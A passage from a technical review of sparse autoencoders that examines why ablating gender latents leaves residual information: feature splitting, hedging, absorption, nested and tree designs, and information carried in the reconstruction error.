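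The assumption of independent noise is optimistic. If the noise in every pair of latents has a correlation of 0.1, the 51 latents together allow an accuracy of only about 61%, because shared noise does not average out. But latents that split a concept may fire in place of one another on different texts, which would make the correlation negative and the accuracy higher. The probe also has to distinguish the latents' directions from everything else in the activation.

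*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) deliberately produced something close to a tail by combining eight SAEs for Pythia-70M that differed only in their random starting weights and averaging their reconstructions. This is equivalent to one large SAE that contains all the latents of the eight, each at an eighth of its activation. A concept that all eight learned appears eight times, so twenty ablations might cover only two or three distinct concepts.

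SCR is the share of lost accuracy that an ablation recovers, here an ablation of 20 gender latents. For professors and nurses, the averaged ensemble scored 0.021, and a single SAE with the same total number of latents scored 0.047. A different ensemble scored highest, at 0.066. Each of its SAEs was trained on the error left by the previous ones, which discourages duplicates. The averaged ensemble also had the lowest mean score for the three other pairs of professions.

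Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the averaged ensemble may have had more than 20 similar gender latents, all of which would have to be ablated before accuracy improved. That fits the result, but the ordering stayed similar when they ablated more latents. The scores were also all small, and even the best ensemble recovered less than 7% of the possible improvement for any pair.

### Wider dictionaries in SAEBench

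If splitting lengthens the tail, ablating a fixed number of latents should remove less of an attribute from a wider SAE. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B, at widths of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. As width grew, reconstruction and automated ratings of how easy each latent was to interpret both improved, but for most designs, SCR at a fixed number of ablated latents got worse.

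They found the same trend in the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have from about 16,000 to a million latents. Scores on SCR and on TPP, the multi-class test, fell at larger widths in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In GPT-2 Small, Leask and colleagues also found that TPP scores tended to fall as width increased, though not at every step.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be due to feature splitting or absorption, in which narrower latents take over a general latent's role on some inputs. They also consider whether the test simply modifies a smaller fraction of a wider SAE, since 20 latents are about 0.12% of 16,000 but only 0.03% of 65,000. They argue that this does not fully explain the decline, because the decline persisted whether they ablated 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 500 latents.

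Their check does not fully rule out the rival explanation. It ablates the same number of latents at both widths, so the fraction ablated in the wider SAE is always about a quarter of that in the narrower one. Ablating 5 latents in the narrower SAE and 20 in the wider one would hold the fraction roughly constant. However, the fraction matters only if the wider SAE has more latents that carry gender. If gender took up twenty latents in each SAE, ablating those twenty would work equally well in both. The SCR result alone can't show whether the extra gender latents come from splitting or hold information that the narrower SAE had left in its reconstruction error.

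Training length may also matter. Every SAE in the comparison saw 500 million tokens regardless of width, and Karvonen and colleagues remark that larger dictionaries may benefit from longer training. Their main text describes Matryoshka SAEs as the only design that improves with width on these tests, but according to the caption of a more detailed chart, the basic ReLU design also improved on SCR between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, though it had the lowest scores of all.

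In the reliability audit described earlier, which used artificial data, SCR tracked the true features moderately well with 10 latents ablated but not with 100 or 500. The decline at small numbers of ablations is therefore the better evidence for splitting, and the persistence up to 500 is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Matryoshka SAEs

*Matryoshka* SAEs, named after nested Russian dolls, try to keep general latents intact as the dictionary grows. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced them. The latents have a fixed order, and several nested groups, each starting from the first latent, must reconstruct the activation on their own. With $\hat{x}_m$ for the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the loss is

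$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \left( \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \le m} f_i \right).$$

The sum runs over the group sizes, for example 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. Versions that keep only the largest activations omit the penalty. A group of 128 latents has no room for dozens of narrow gender latents, so a single general gender latent reduces its error more. Narrow latents can still appear later in the order, but they can't replace the general one without making the small group's reconstruction worse. The design improved targeted concept erasure and reduced absorption on Gemma-2-2B and on a model trained on children's stories, though reconstruction was slightly worse.

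In SAEBench, the SCR scores of Matryoshka SAEs generally rose with width. Karvonen and colleagues report that these nested designs beat the others by 30 to 40% on metrics such as SCR and absorption. Their advantage was clearest when between 40 and 200 latents were active at a time, and often disappeared above 200. The ranking of designs was stable when 5 to 50 latents were ablated, but not when 500 were. The SCR advantage did not appear in Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to a small model's weaker representation of professions and demographic groups.

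*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful latents will reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level. A list of gender latents from one Matryoshka SAE may therefore be a poor guide to those in another.

### Why a narrow dictionary is not the answer

A narrow SAE, chosen to avoid the splitting seen in wide ones, can mix concepts together. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an SAE has too few latents to represent two correlated concepts separately, it can lower its reconstruction error by mixing some of one concept into the latent for the other. The paper calls this feature hedging.

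Their simplest case has two orthogonal concepts of length 1, $g_1$ and $g_2$, and a single latent. The second concept appears only together with the first. Let $P_1$ be the probability that $g_1$ appears alone and $P_{12}$ the probability that both appear. If the encoder and decoder share the direction $\cos\theta\,g_1 + \sin\theta\,g_2$, and there is no bias or sparsity penalty, the expected reconstruction error is

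$$P_1 \sin^2\theta + P_{12}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

At $\theta = 0$, where the latent represents only $g_1$, the slope of the error is $-2P_{12}$, so mixing in a little of $g_2$ reduces the error if the two concepts ever appear together. The error is smallest where $\tan 2\theta = 2P_{12}/P_1$. Chanin and colleagues used $P_1 = 0.20$ and $P_{12} = 0.05$, which makes the predicted component of $g_2$ about 0.24 times as large as that of $g_1$. The SAE they trained had a ratio of about a quarter. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because the mixed latent was active no more often than a pure one would have been.

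When two concepts were correlated without one implying the other, as gender and profession are, a single latent mixed them under a weak sparsity penalty but learned one cleanly under a strong penalty. When the concepts tended to exclude each other, the latent included a negative component of the other concept, and a stronger penalty did not remove it. An SAE with enough latents for both concepts learned them separately.

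A narrow SAE with a latent for nursing but none for gender could therefore put some gender information into the nursing latent. Ablating that latent would damage the profession signal, but leaving it active would keep the gender information in the activation.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and trained it further, alongside an unchanged copy. They measured how far the old latents' directions had shifted along the new ones and subtracted the shift expected by chance. A shift suggests that the old latents had contained part of what the new ones learned. Across widths from 128 to 65,536 on Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents, but it never reached zero.

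Matryoshka SAEs have this problem in their innermost groups, which are in effect narrow SAEs. Chanin and colleagues tried reducing the inner groups' weight in the loss. They gave each group in a five-group Matryoshka SAE a fixed fraction of the next larger group's weight and trained ten SAEs at each setting. A fraction of about 0.75 did better on TPP than either equal weights or an ordinary SAE. SCR was better at higher fractions, which give the inner groups more weight. They had expected SCR and TPP to agree and say they do not fully understand why they didn't. No setting is yet clearly best for removing an attribute.

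### The cost of ablating more latents

Latents further down the ranking often carry other content, so ablating more of the long tail to remove the attribute can remove that content too.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how much the most active latents overlap between concepts. For each of four parts of speech, they took the 80 latents with the highest average activation. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, around 18% of these were common to all four parts of speech, and so were not specific to one concept. The overlap was around 38% for the model's own neurons, and a 65,000-latent SAE had less overlap than the smaller one.

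They then compared full masking, which sets a concept's highly active latents to zero, with four methods that suppress activations only partly. Their own method, attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP), estimates from an activation's size how likely it is to have come from the target concept. For latent $i$ and target concept $c$, it replaces the activation $f_i$ with

$$\tilde f_i = \bigl(1 - \pi_i(f_i)\bigr) f_i, \qquad \pi_i(f_i) = \frac{p(f_i \mid c)}{\sum_m p(f_i \mid m)},$$

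where the sum runs over all the concepts in the dataset. If a value is typical only of the target, $\pi_i$ is near 1 and the activation almost vanishes. If four concepts are equally likely to produce the value, the latent keeps 75% of its activation. APP leaves values more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target's mean unchanged, because the estimates there are unreliable.

The results below are for a 65,000-latent SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with 93 latents active on average. Selectivity is the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, so a smaller increase means less damage.

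| Dataset | Selectivity, APP | Selectivity, full masking | Perplexity increase, APP | Perplexity increase, full masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.302 | 0 | 0.342 | 1.712 |
| News topics | 0.601 | 0.602 | 0.230 | 4.763 |
| Emotions | 0.231 | 0.120 | 0.075 | 5.462 |
| DBpedia categories | 0.399 | 0.275 | 0.114 | 3.892 |
| Named entities | 0.507 | 0.382 | 0.161 | 3.046 |

Full masking was about as selective as APP on news topics, but it increased perplexity about twenty times as much. On parts of speech it was not selective, reducing accuracy on the target no more than accuracy on the others. Across all the SAEs tested on Gemma-2-2B, full masking ranked last on 36 of 40 selectivity measures, including a version based on the model's confidence, and caused the largest increase in perplexity every time.

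These figures probably overstate how much an attribution-based ablation would harm the model's predictions. Full masking here picks latents that are highly active for the target, even if they are just as active for other concepts. The attribution score gives little weight to such latents, such as the full-stop latent in the earlier example. Zeroing that latent would harm the model's predictions without removing any particular concept.

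APP was more selective with the 65,000-latent SAE than with the 16,000-latent one on most datasets, although SCR usually declined with width. Both findings can hold. Changing narrower latents affects less unrelated information, which improves selectivity, but a fixed number of them covers less of the attribute. APP is not limited to a fixed number because it can adjust every latent in the SAE.

Lower damage does not imply lower leakage, however. Fereidouni and colleagues measured accuracy, confidence and perplexity, none of which measures what a newly trained probe could recover. Another of their partial methods, AURA, multiplies each selected latent by a constant factor. If that factor is 0.3, the latent's contribution to the activation is weaker but still varies with the attribute exactly as before. A new probe can compensate by giving the latent's direction more weight, as long as other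 activity along that direction does not obscure the signal. Zeroing the latent removes its contribution completely, but also removes everything else the latent carried.

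## Feature absorption: exceptions carried by more specific latents

A latent can represent "female" correctly on most words about women but be inactive on some. On "actress", for instance, a latent for that one word may carry the female direction instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. Ablating the "female" latent has no effect on "actress", because the latent's activation there is already zero.

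Absorption is a kind of feature splitting that is harder to notice than ordinary splitting, which tends to follow distinctions a person could guess. For example, in one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Anyone looking for "starts with L" would find both and could ablate both. With absorption, a general latent's label looks right, but the latent has exceptions that can't be guessed from the label.

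### Why training favours the exceptions

Let $u$ be the direction for "female" and $w$ an orthogonal direction for whatever is specific to "actress", both of length 1. The activation is $u$ on "she" and $u + w$ on "actress". With one latent for $u$ and one for $w$, the sparsity penalty on "actress" is $2\lambda$. A single "actress" latent along $u + w$ gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$ if the "female" latent is inactive, as with the "blue square" latent in the earlier example. Unlike in that example, the general latent remains, because the SAE still uses it to reconstruct "she".

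A small change to the encoder can produce this exception. If the "female" latent's encoder direction is $u - w$, its activation is 1 on "she" and $(u - w)\cdot(u + w) = 0$ on "actress". Its decoder direction is still $u$, so the latent detects "female and not actress" but adds "female" to the reconstruction.

No other arrangement has a lower penalty in this example. Each active latent adds a vector whose length equals its activation, so if we ignore the decoder's bias, the activations must add up to at least the length of the vector they reconstruct. That length is $\sqrt{2}$ for $u + w$, and absorption reaches this minimum.

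Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases. They describe its degree by a number $\delta$ from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The general latent has encoder direction $u - \delta w$ and decoder direction $u$, and the specific latent has encoder direction $w$ and decoder direction $w + \delta u$. On "actress" their activations are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

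$$(1-\delta)\,u + (w + \delta u) = u + w$$

for every $\delta$. If the two concepts occur together with probability $P_{12}$ and the general one occurs alone with probability $P_1$, the expected penalty is

$$\lambda\,\bigl[P_{12}\,(2 - \delta) + P_1\bigr].$$

Its slope is $-\lambda P_{12}$, so more absorption always lowers the loss if the specific concept ever occurs.

In the proof, the specific latent's decoder direction can grow longer than 1, which by itself makes the sparsity penalty under absorption look smaller. But absorption still lowers the penalty when the length is fixed at 1. The specific latent's activation becomes $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the penalty on "actress", $\lambda\,(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2})$, falls steadily from $2\lambda$ to $1.41\lambda$ as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1.

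A lower loss does not guarantee that training will find this solution, so Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial activations with four orthogonal features. The SAE learned each feature cleanly when the features occurred independently, but it learned the absorbed solution when one feature occurred only together with another. An SAE that kept only the largest activations instead of using a sparsity penalty also learned an absorbed solution on a slightly larger example.

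Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied, one latent could no longer reproduce every combination, and the general latent was weakly active as a correction. Its activation was 0.22 when both features were at full strength, compared with 1.00 when the general feature was alone. In another test, where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent's activation fell only to 0.67 when both were present.

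### What the ablation leaves behind

The table compares the two solutions before and after ablating the "female" latent.

| Word | Penalty, separate latents | Penalty, absorption | Left after ablation, separate latents | Left after ablation, absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "she" | $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ | nothing | nothing |
| "actress" | $2\lambda$ | $1.41\lambda$ | $w$ | $u + w$ |

Suppose words like "actress" make up a fifth of the gendered words in a set of biographies. Averaged over all gendered words, the ablation leaves a fifth of the female direction. But words like "actress" keep the whole direction while the rest lose it, so a probe detects gender in "actress" as well as before.

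Exceptions also make gender detectable from whole biographies. If a woman's biography contains five gendered words and each has an independent one-in-five chance of being an exception, the chance of at least one exception is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. If men's biographies never contain $u$, a classifier that answers "woman" when it finds $u$ in any word and "man" otherwise would be right about all the men and 67% of the women. Its accuracy would be 84% on equal numbers of men and women.

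When absorption is partial, ablating the general latent removes only the part of the attribute that this latent still carries. If its activation on a word is 0.22, the ablation removes about a fifth of the female direction on that word, and at 0.67 it removes about two thirds.

Ablating the "actress" latent as well would remove the rest of $u$, but it would also remove $w$, the information that the person acts, which is useful to a profession classifier. Subtracting only the latent's component along $u$ would avoid this loss, but it requires an estimate of $u$, for example from a probe. Either method also requires finding the latent, which a ranking by group averages tends to miss.

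### Why the top examples look fine

People usually label a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active. These examples show the latent's precision (how often the concept is present when the latent is active) but not its recall (how often the latent is active when the concept is present). If a latent is inactive on "actress", that word cannot appear among its top examples. The "actress" latent's examples would all contain the word, and a reader might well label that latent as being about acting.

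Automated labelling has much the same weakness. In SAEBench, a language model describes a latent and then predicts which of 14 text sequences activate it. Two are the latent's strongest examples, two more come from texts that activate it, and ten are random. A rare exception would seldom appear among ten random sequences. This may help explain why Karvonen and colleagues found that wider SAEs had better interpretability ratings but worse absorption.

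Finding the exceptions requires an independent list of inputs on which the latent should be active.

### The spelling experiments

Chanin and colleagues chose spelling because such a list is easy to make when no one disputes a word's first letter. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the new word's position and looked for the latent that best matched the probe. They did this for all the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

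Most letters had one or two obvious matching latents, but these latents did not classify words as well as the probes in any SAE. In the sparsest SAEs, where few latents are active at a time, the matching latents tended to have high precision and low recall.

One SAE at layer 3 had a latent that detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. It was inactive on "short", but a latent for variants of that word was active. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the general latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

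To test whether the model used this contribution, they ablated each latent and measured the change in the model's score for the correct letter relative to its average score for the other letters. Ablating the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. After they removed the component along the probe from the "short" latent's direction, ablating the latent had no significant effect. The model was therefore using that component, rather than something else about the word, to give the first letter.

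Their absorption rate is the share of such cases among the words that the probe classifies correctly. A word counts if all the general latents for its letter are inactive and another latent has the largest ablation effect by at least 1.0. That latent's cosine similarity with the probe must also exceed 0.025. To avoid counting ordinary splitting as absorption, they treated additional latents as general if each raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, as the two "L" latents did.

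They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they trained themselves on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, and its rate varied greatly between letters.

In the blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (2026), which has public code, Jakub Dvořák repeated the spelling task on 16,000-latent SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The absorption rate averaged 3.2%, with 12.7% when 22 latents were active at a time and 1.0% when 445 were. These rates are all lower than the one-in-five share in the earlier example, but Dvořák notes that they are about a third of SAEBench's figures for SAEs of the same type.

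Another experiment by Chanin and colleagues comes closer to removing an attribute. They set the general latent for a word's true first letter to zero and raised the latent for a different letter to its usual level. With the best SAEs at layers 7 to 9, the model's answer often changed to the new letter. But the edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others, which the averages don't show. Absorption would produce this pattern, although they did not check whether the unaffected words were the absorbed ones.

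### From a causal measure to a projection

The original measure is deliberately strict. It requires the general latents to be completely inactive, so it misses partial absorption, and it also misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. Chanin and colleagues therefore think it probably underestimates absorption. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another position.

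Karvonen and colleagues replaced the ablation effect in SAEBench with a projection onto the probe direction, an option that Chanin and colleagues had also described. In some SAEs, they found, most cases of absorption were partial, shared among several latents, or both. With $G$ for the general latents and $B$ for the absorbing ones, the score for a word is

$$s = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} f_i\,(v_i \cdot p)}{\sum_{i \in B} f_i\,(v_i \cdot p) + \sum_{i \in G} f_i\,(v_i \cdot p)} .$$

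Each term is a latent's contribution along the probe direction $p$. If the general latent contributes 1 and the "short" latent contributes 3, the score is 0.75. The score is zero if the general latents account for the activation's whole projection onto $p$. The SAE's absorption score is the average of these scores over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption by this measure increased with SAE width in every design they tested, though only slightly in the nested Matryoshka SAEs. It was lower in SAEs with more latents active at a time.

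The definition of $B$ matters a lot. SAEBench has thresholds for how closely an absorbing latent must match the probe and how much of the projection the absorbing latents must supply, but its published settings of $-1$ and 0 exclude nothing, so any latent outside $G$ that contributes a positive amount along $p$ counts as absorbing. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes an SAE design for features with two opposite directions, used the same test with thresholds of 0.025 and 0.4.

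Suppose that the activation's projection onto $p$ is 1.0, the general latent contributes 0.6 of it, and thirty unrelated latents contribute 0.01 each. With SAEBench's settings the score is $0.3/0.9$, or 0.33, although none of the thirty has taken over the general latent's role. With the stricter settings the score is 0, because 0.3 is less than the required 0.4. Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

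### Does the projection find too much?

Dvořák tested whether the causal and projection measures agree outside spelling, mainly on whether a word is capitalised. He used a version of the projection measure that counts a word only if one latent outside the general set contributes at least three times as much as the next largest contributor. By this measure, 12% of 130 words showed absorption, compared with 3% when he replaced the probe with a random direction. By the causal measure, none of the 727 words tested on Gemma-2-2B showed absorption, nor did any of the 273 tested on Gemma-2-9B.

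He ruled out some simple explanations. Gemma-2-9B identified capitalised words with 91% accuracy, so it could do the task. At the same layer and sparsity, the causal measure did detect absorption for spelling, at a rate of 4.5%. When he made the spelling task harder, so that accuracy fell to about 90%, the measure still detected absorption at rates between 1.7% and 3.5%. He concludes that the projection measure overestimates absorption for a property like capitalisation, which the SAE may spread across several latents.

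The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The 95% confidence intervals for the 12% and the 3% overlap slightly, at about 8%. Capitalisation is the only property outside spelling for which Dvořák had enough words, and all his SAEs come from Gemma Scope. He acknowledges these limits. His projection measure also differs from SAEBench's score, which does not require one dominant latent, so his percentages do not measure the error in SAEBench's scores.

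The two measures could plausibly disagree more widely. When Guo and colleagues ablated single latents on other tasks, the effect that a probe implied was typically 7.5 to 11 times too large, even when it had the same sign as the measured effect.

The causal measure also varies with how well the model does the task. In Dvořák's spelling tests, it rose from 1.1 to 3.0% as the model's accuracy rose from 53 to 97%, while the projection measure stayed at about 60%. A model that is bad at a task may have the relevant information in its activations without using it well, in which case the causal measure would show little absorption.

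Which measure is better depends on the purpose of the ablation. An absorbing latent that has no effect on the output is harmless if the aim is to stop the model from relying on gender, but not if the aim is to remove gender from the activations, because the latent still carries gender information. The projection measure is better suited to the second aim, provided that its thresholds exclude small accidental overlaps.

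### Searching for absorption with a second SAE

Both measures need a probe, which requires labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance. A proposed alternative is to look for pairs of latents that have similar effects on later computation but are never active on the same token, such as the "female" and "actress" latents from the toy example.

The method ablates each latent in one SAE and records how the activation of every latent in a second SAE changes. The second SAE can be trained on a slightly later layer, or on the same layer from different random starting weights. Ablating the "female" latent on the token "she" lowers the activation of a latent in the second SAE that detects $u$. Ablating the "actress" latent on the token "actress" lowers the activation of that same latent and of one that detects $w$. Because both ablations affect the latent that detects $u$, "female" and "actress"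 are a possible case of absorption.

This works only if the second SAE lacks the same exception. If its "female" latent is also inactive on "actress", ablating the two latents in the first SAE affects different latents in the second, and the connection disappears.

In a trial on Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope SAEs, the similarity of two latents' effects did not correlate strongly with whether the pair looked like absorption on inspection. Some pairs were unrelated, and others could be active together but had not been in roughly a million prompts. Two single-word latents, such as one for "Barack" and one for "Obama", could have similar effects without ever being active on the same token, although neither had absorbed the other. In a search for gender, latents for "wife" and "mother" might be mistaken for absorption in the same way.

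### Building the hierarchy into the SAE

Another approach is to prevent absorption during training. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, arrange latents in levels and assign each specific latent (the child) to a more general one (its parent) or to the root of the tree. A child can be active only when its parent is:

$$f^*_{\text{child}} = \begin{cases} f_{\text{child}} & \text{if } f^*_{\text{parent}} > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

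If "actress" is a child of "female", the SAE can no longer turn off the "female" latent on the word "actress" and let the "actress" latent carry both directions.

The rule alone does not ensure that the parent contributes much, since an activation barely above zero satisfies it. In one of their SAEs, Cao and colleagues found a latent for times such as "morning" that was weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so it could serve as the parent of a latent for political words. They therefore also train the upper levels to reconstruct the activation without the lower ones, as a Matryoshka SAE does. This pushes the parent's direction towards the concepts of its children. During training, the method periodically moves children that have stopped activating to parents that need more children.

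Tree SAEs were compared with three other designs on GPT-2 Small, using about 24,000 latents and several sparsity levels. Tree SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs had similar absorption scores, and both did better than an ordinary SAE that keeps only the largest activations. Matching Pursuit, also intended to learn hierarchies, had the best reconstruction but did much worse than the ordinary SAE on absorption. Tree SAEs reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka SAEs and had less absorption when the dictionary was small. At about 49,000 latents, the two performed about equally.

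Absorption can still occur in parts of this structure, because latents attached to the root can activate freely. Halfway through training, Cao and colleagues move all remaining inactive latents to the root. They also report that the design has many inactive latents and that some pairs are still unrelated in meaning.

A tree may suit gender particularly badly because each latent has only one parent. "Actress" belongs under both "female" and something like "performer". If training assigns it to "performer", the rule does nothing to keep the "female" latent active on that word. Cao and colleagues did not test removing an attribute, so the design's effect on residual leakage is unknown.

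### From spelling to gender

Some gendered words, such as "actress" and "mother", imply "female" much as "short" implies "starts with S" in the spelling case. First names imply gender less reliably, since a few people have names that are more common for the other gender. The artificial example with 95% co-occurrence suggests that absorption would be partial for names. Cao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical latent for female names that is inactive on "Lily".

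"Nurse" is a different case because it makes "female" more likely without implying it. Absorption improves sparsity only when the two concepts occur together, so the spelling results are weak evidence that a "nurse" latent would absorb the female direction. Gender is more likely to enter that latent through feature hedging, which needs only a correlation.

Absorption rates for spelling also count each word in the vocabulary once, while biographies repeat some words often. Common words are not necessarily less prone to absorption, because the saving in the proof is proportional to $P_{12}$, the probability that the specific concept occurs. A dedicated latent for a frequent word like "she" would therefore save more than one for "actress". If training produced such a latent, ablating the general "female" latent could miss the most common cue.

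Absorption may be less of a problem for gender than for first letters. A word's first letter depends only on the word, but a model may also represent a person's gender at neutral words later in the sentence. A latent for one of those neutral words is less likely to absorb the female direction, because the word occurs in texts about both men and women. None of these studies measured how much of the gender signal lies at such positions, or how often a "female" latent has exceptions. To find exceptions, one could train a gender probe on individual tokens and list the gendered words that it classifies correctly but that don't activate the "female" latent.

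The risk is greatest when someone ablates a single general latent chosen by its label. Marks and colleagues ablated 55 latents, chosen for their effect on the classifier. If latents for individual words had absorbed gender information that the classifier was using, this selection could have included them, while a search for a latent labelled "female" would have missed them.

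## Information in the part the autoencoder does not reconstruct

A researcher who finds an absorbing latent can at least ablate it. The reconstruction error $\varepsilon$, which most ablation experiments add back, has no latent of its own. Ablating every latent in the dictionary would still leave

$$x' = b + \varepsilon .$$

The bias $b$ is the same for every input, so anything a probe could still detect would have to come from the error $\varepsilon$. Ablating fewer latents leaves the same $\varepsilon$ in place, so choosing latents better cannot remove the part of an attribute that lies in the error.

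### Why experimenters keep the error

Without the error, an ablation changes every activation, including those on which none of the chosen latents is active:

$$x'_{\text{drop}} - x = -\sum_{i \in S} f_i v_i - \varepsilon .$$

The part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder does not reconstruct, called the error term, can carry information the model needs. Marks and colleagues looked for small sets of latents and error terms that could account for a behaviour of Pythia-70M. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model and limited how much of its performance any such set could reproduce. Removing the error terms of the attention and feed-forward outputs did less damage.

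In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) tried to make language models forget individual authors. Replacing activations with their full reconstructions made the models worse on material they were supposed to remember, even before any latents were removed. The researchers therefore subtract latents from the original activation, which keeps the reconstruction error.

Even very large SAEs fail to reconstruct some information that the model uses. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4's activations were replaced with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent SAE. This raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

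The damage also suggests what the error contains. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes earlier work in which replacing an activation with its reconstruction harmed predictions more than a random change of the same size. The replacement did about as much harm as a change along the difference between two real activations. SAE errors thus affect the model much as ordinary differences between texts do, such as differences in gender.

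### How a small error can carry a clear attribute

The 1 to 15% of variance that Marks and colleagues' SAEs did not reconstruct could be enough for a probe to detect the attribute. Variance is a total over all directions, while a probe needs only one direction along which the groups differ by more than the noise.

Suppose an activation has 512 coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and the reconstruction error accounts for 5% of the total variance, spread evenly over all directions. The error then has a standard deviation of about 0.22 along any one direction. If the average errors for women and men differ by three standard deviations (0.67) along one direction, a probe trained on the error alone classifies $\Phi(1.5)$, or 93%, of examples correctly. This difference adds only about 0.02% to the total variance of the activations.

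A probe trained on the whole ablated activation may do much worse, because the remaining latents add noise. If the standard deviation along that direction is still about 1, the same difference gives an accuracy of 63%. But if the remaining latents hardly vary along that direction, the accuracy stays near 93%. This is plausible for a concept the SAE has not learned, since the SAE may have no latent that points along the concept's direction.

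The percentages themselves can also mislead. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied unusually large values that occur in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Because of these values, a single direction, the first principal component, can account for most of the variance. An SAE can reconstruct that direction almost perfectly and still miss much of the rest. If the first principal component has a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE makes almost no error along it, then

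$$\frac{\text{share of the other variance missed}}{\text{share of all variance missed}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1} .$$

SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained. Gender information is more likely to lie outside that component, because the component reflects massive activations, which depend little on the input.

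The problem is smaller in many public SAEs. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope and for two collections trained on Llama and GPT-2 models. It was higher for Pythia SAEs (1.49) and the newer Gemma Scope 2 (2.1). At a ratio of 1.49, an SAE that misses 15% of all variance misses about 22% of the variance outside the first principal component. The median for Qwen Scope, a collection for Qwen models, was 98.8, but the ratios fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan excluded activations with extreme values.

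### What the error consists of

If the reconstruction error were random noise, it would carry no information about the attribute. Engels and colleagues tested how well a linear map could predict the error from the activation, using public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the map on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, the map predicted between 15 and 72% of the variance of the error vector. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70 to 95% of its variance explained. The map's predictions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, so the map was not just correcting reconstructions that were too short.

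To explain this, they model an activation as a sum of concepts, each with a direction $g_j$ and a strength $a_j$, plus a dense part $D(x)$ that no small set of directions can represent. Suppose the SAE learns the $m$ most common concepts. If we ignore the bias and give latent $j$ the job of representing concept $j$, the error is

$$\varepsilon = \underbrace{\sum_{j > m} a_j g_j}_{\text{unlearned concepts}} + \underbrace{D(x)}_{\text{dense part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \le m} \left(a_j g_j - f_j v_j\right)}_{\text{introduced by the SAE}} .$$

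Any of the three terms in the reconstruction error can contain information about an attribute. The SAE may have no latent for some gendered expressions, or the model may represent part of gender in a dense form. Even if the SAE has a perfect "female" direction, the third term can contain gender information because the latent's activation can be too small.

The sparsity penalty in the basic SAE has this effect. Say that a word contains the "female" direction $u$ with strength $a$ and that one latent represents it. The loss for this word is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at

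$$f = \max\left(0,\; a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, a word of strength 1 activates the latent at 0.9 and leaves $0.1u$ in the error. Ablating the latent removes $0.9u$, and adding back the error restores $0.1u$. A word of strength 0.08 does not activate the latent, so its whole "female" component goes into the error.

O'Neill and colleagues measured almost no such shrinkage in Gemma Scope or in their own SAEs, which are trained to limit the number of active latents rather than the size of their activations. But these SAEs set a latent to zero when its input is below a threshold, so faint traces of gender on otherwise neutral words could still remain in the reconstruction error.

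#### What changes with width

A wider SAE learns more concepts, so the first of the three terms should shrink. As expected, the linear map predicted a smaller share of the error in wider SAEs. At the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, the part of the error that the map could not predict stayed about the same size across widths when the number of active latents was held constant. At other layers it fell slightly with width, though they compared fewer SAEs there.

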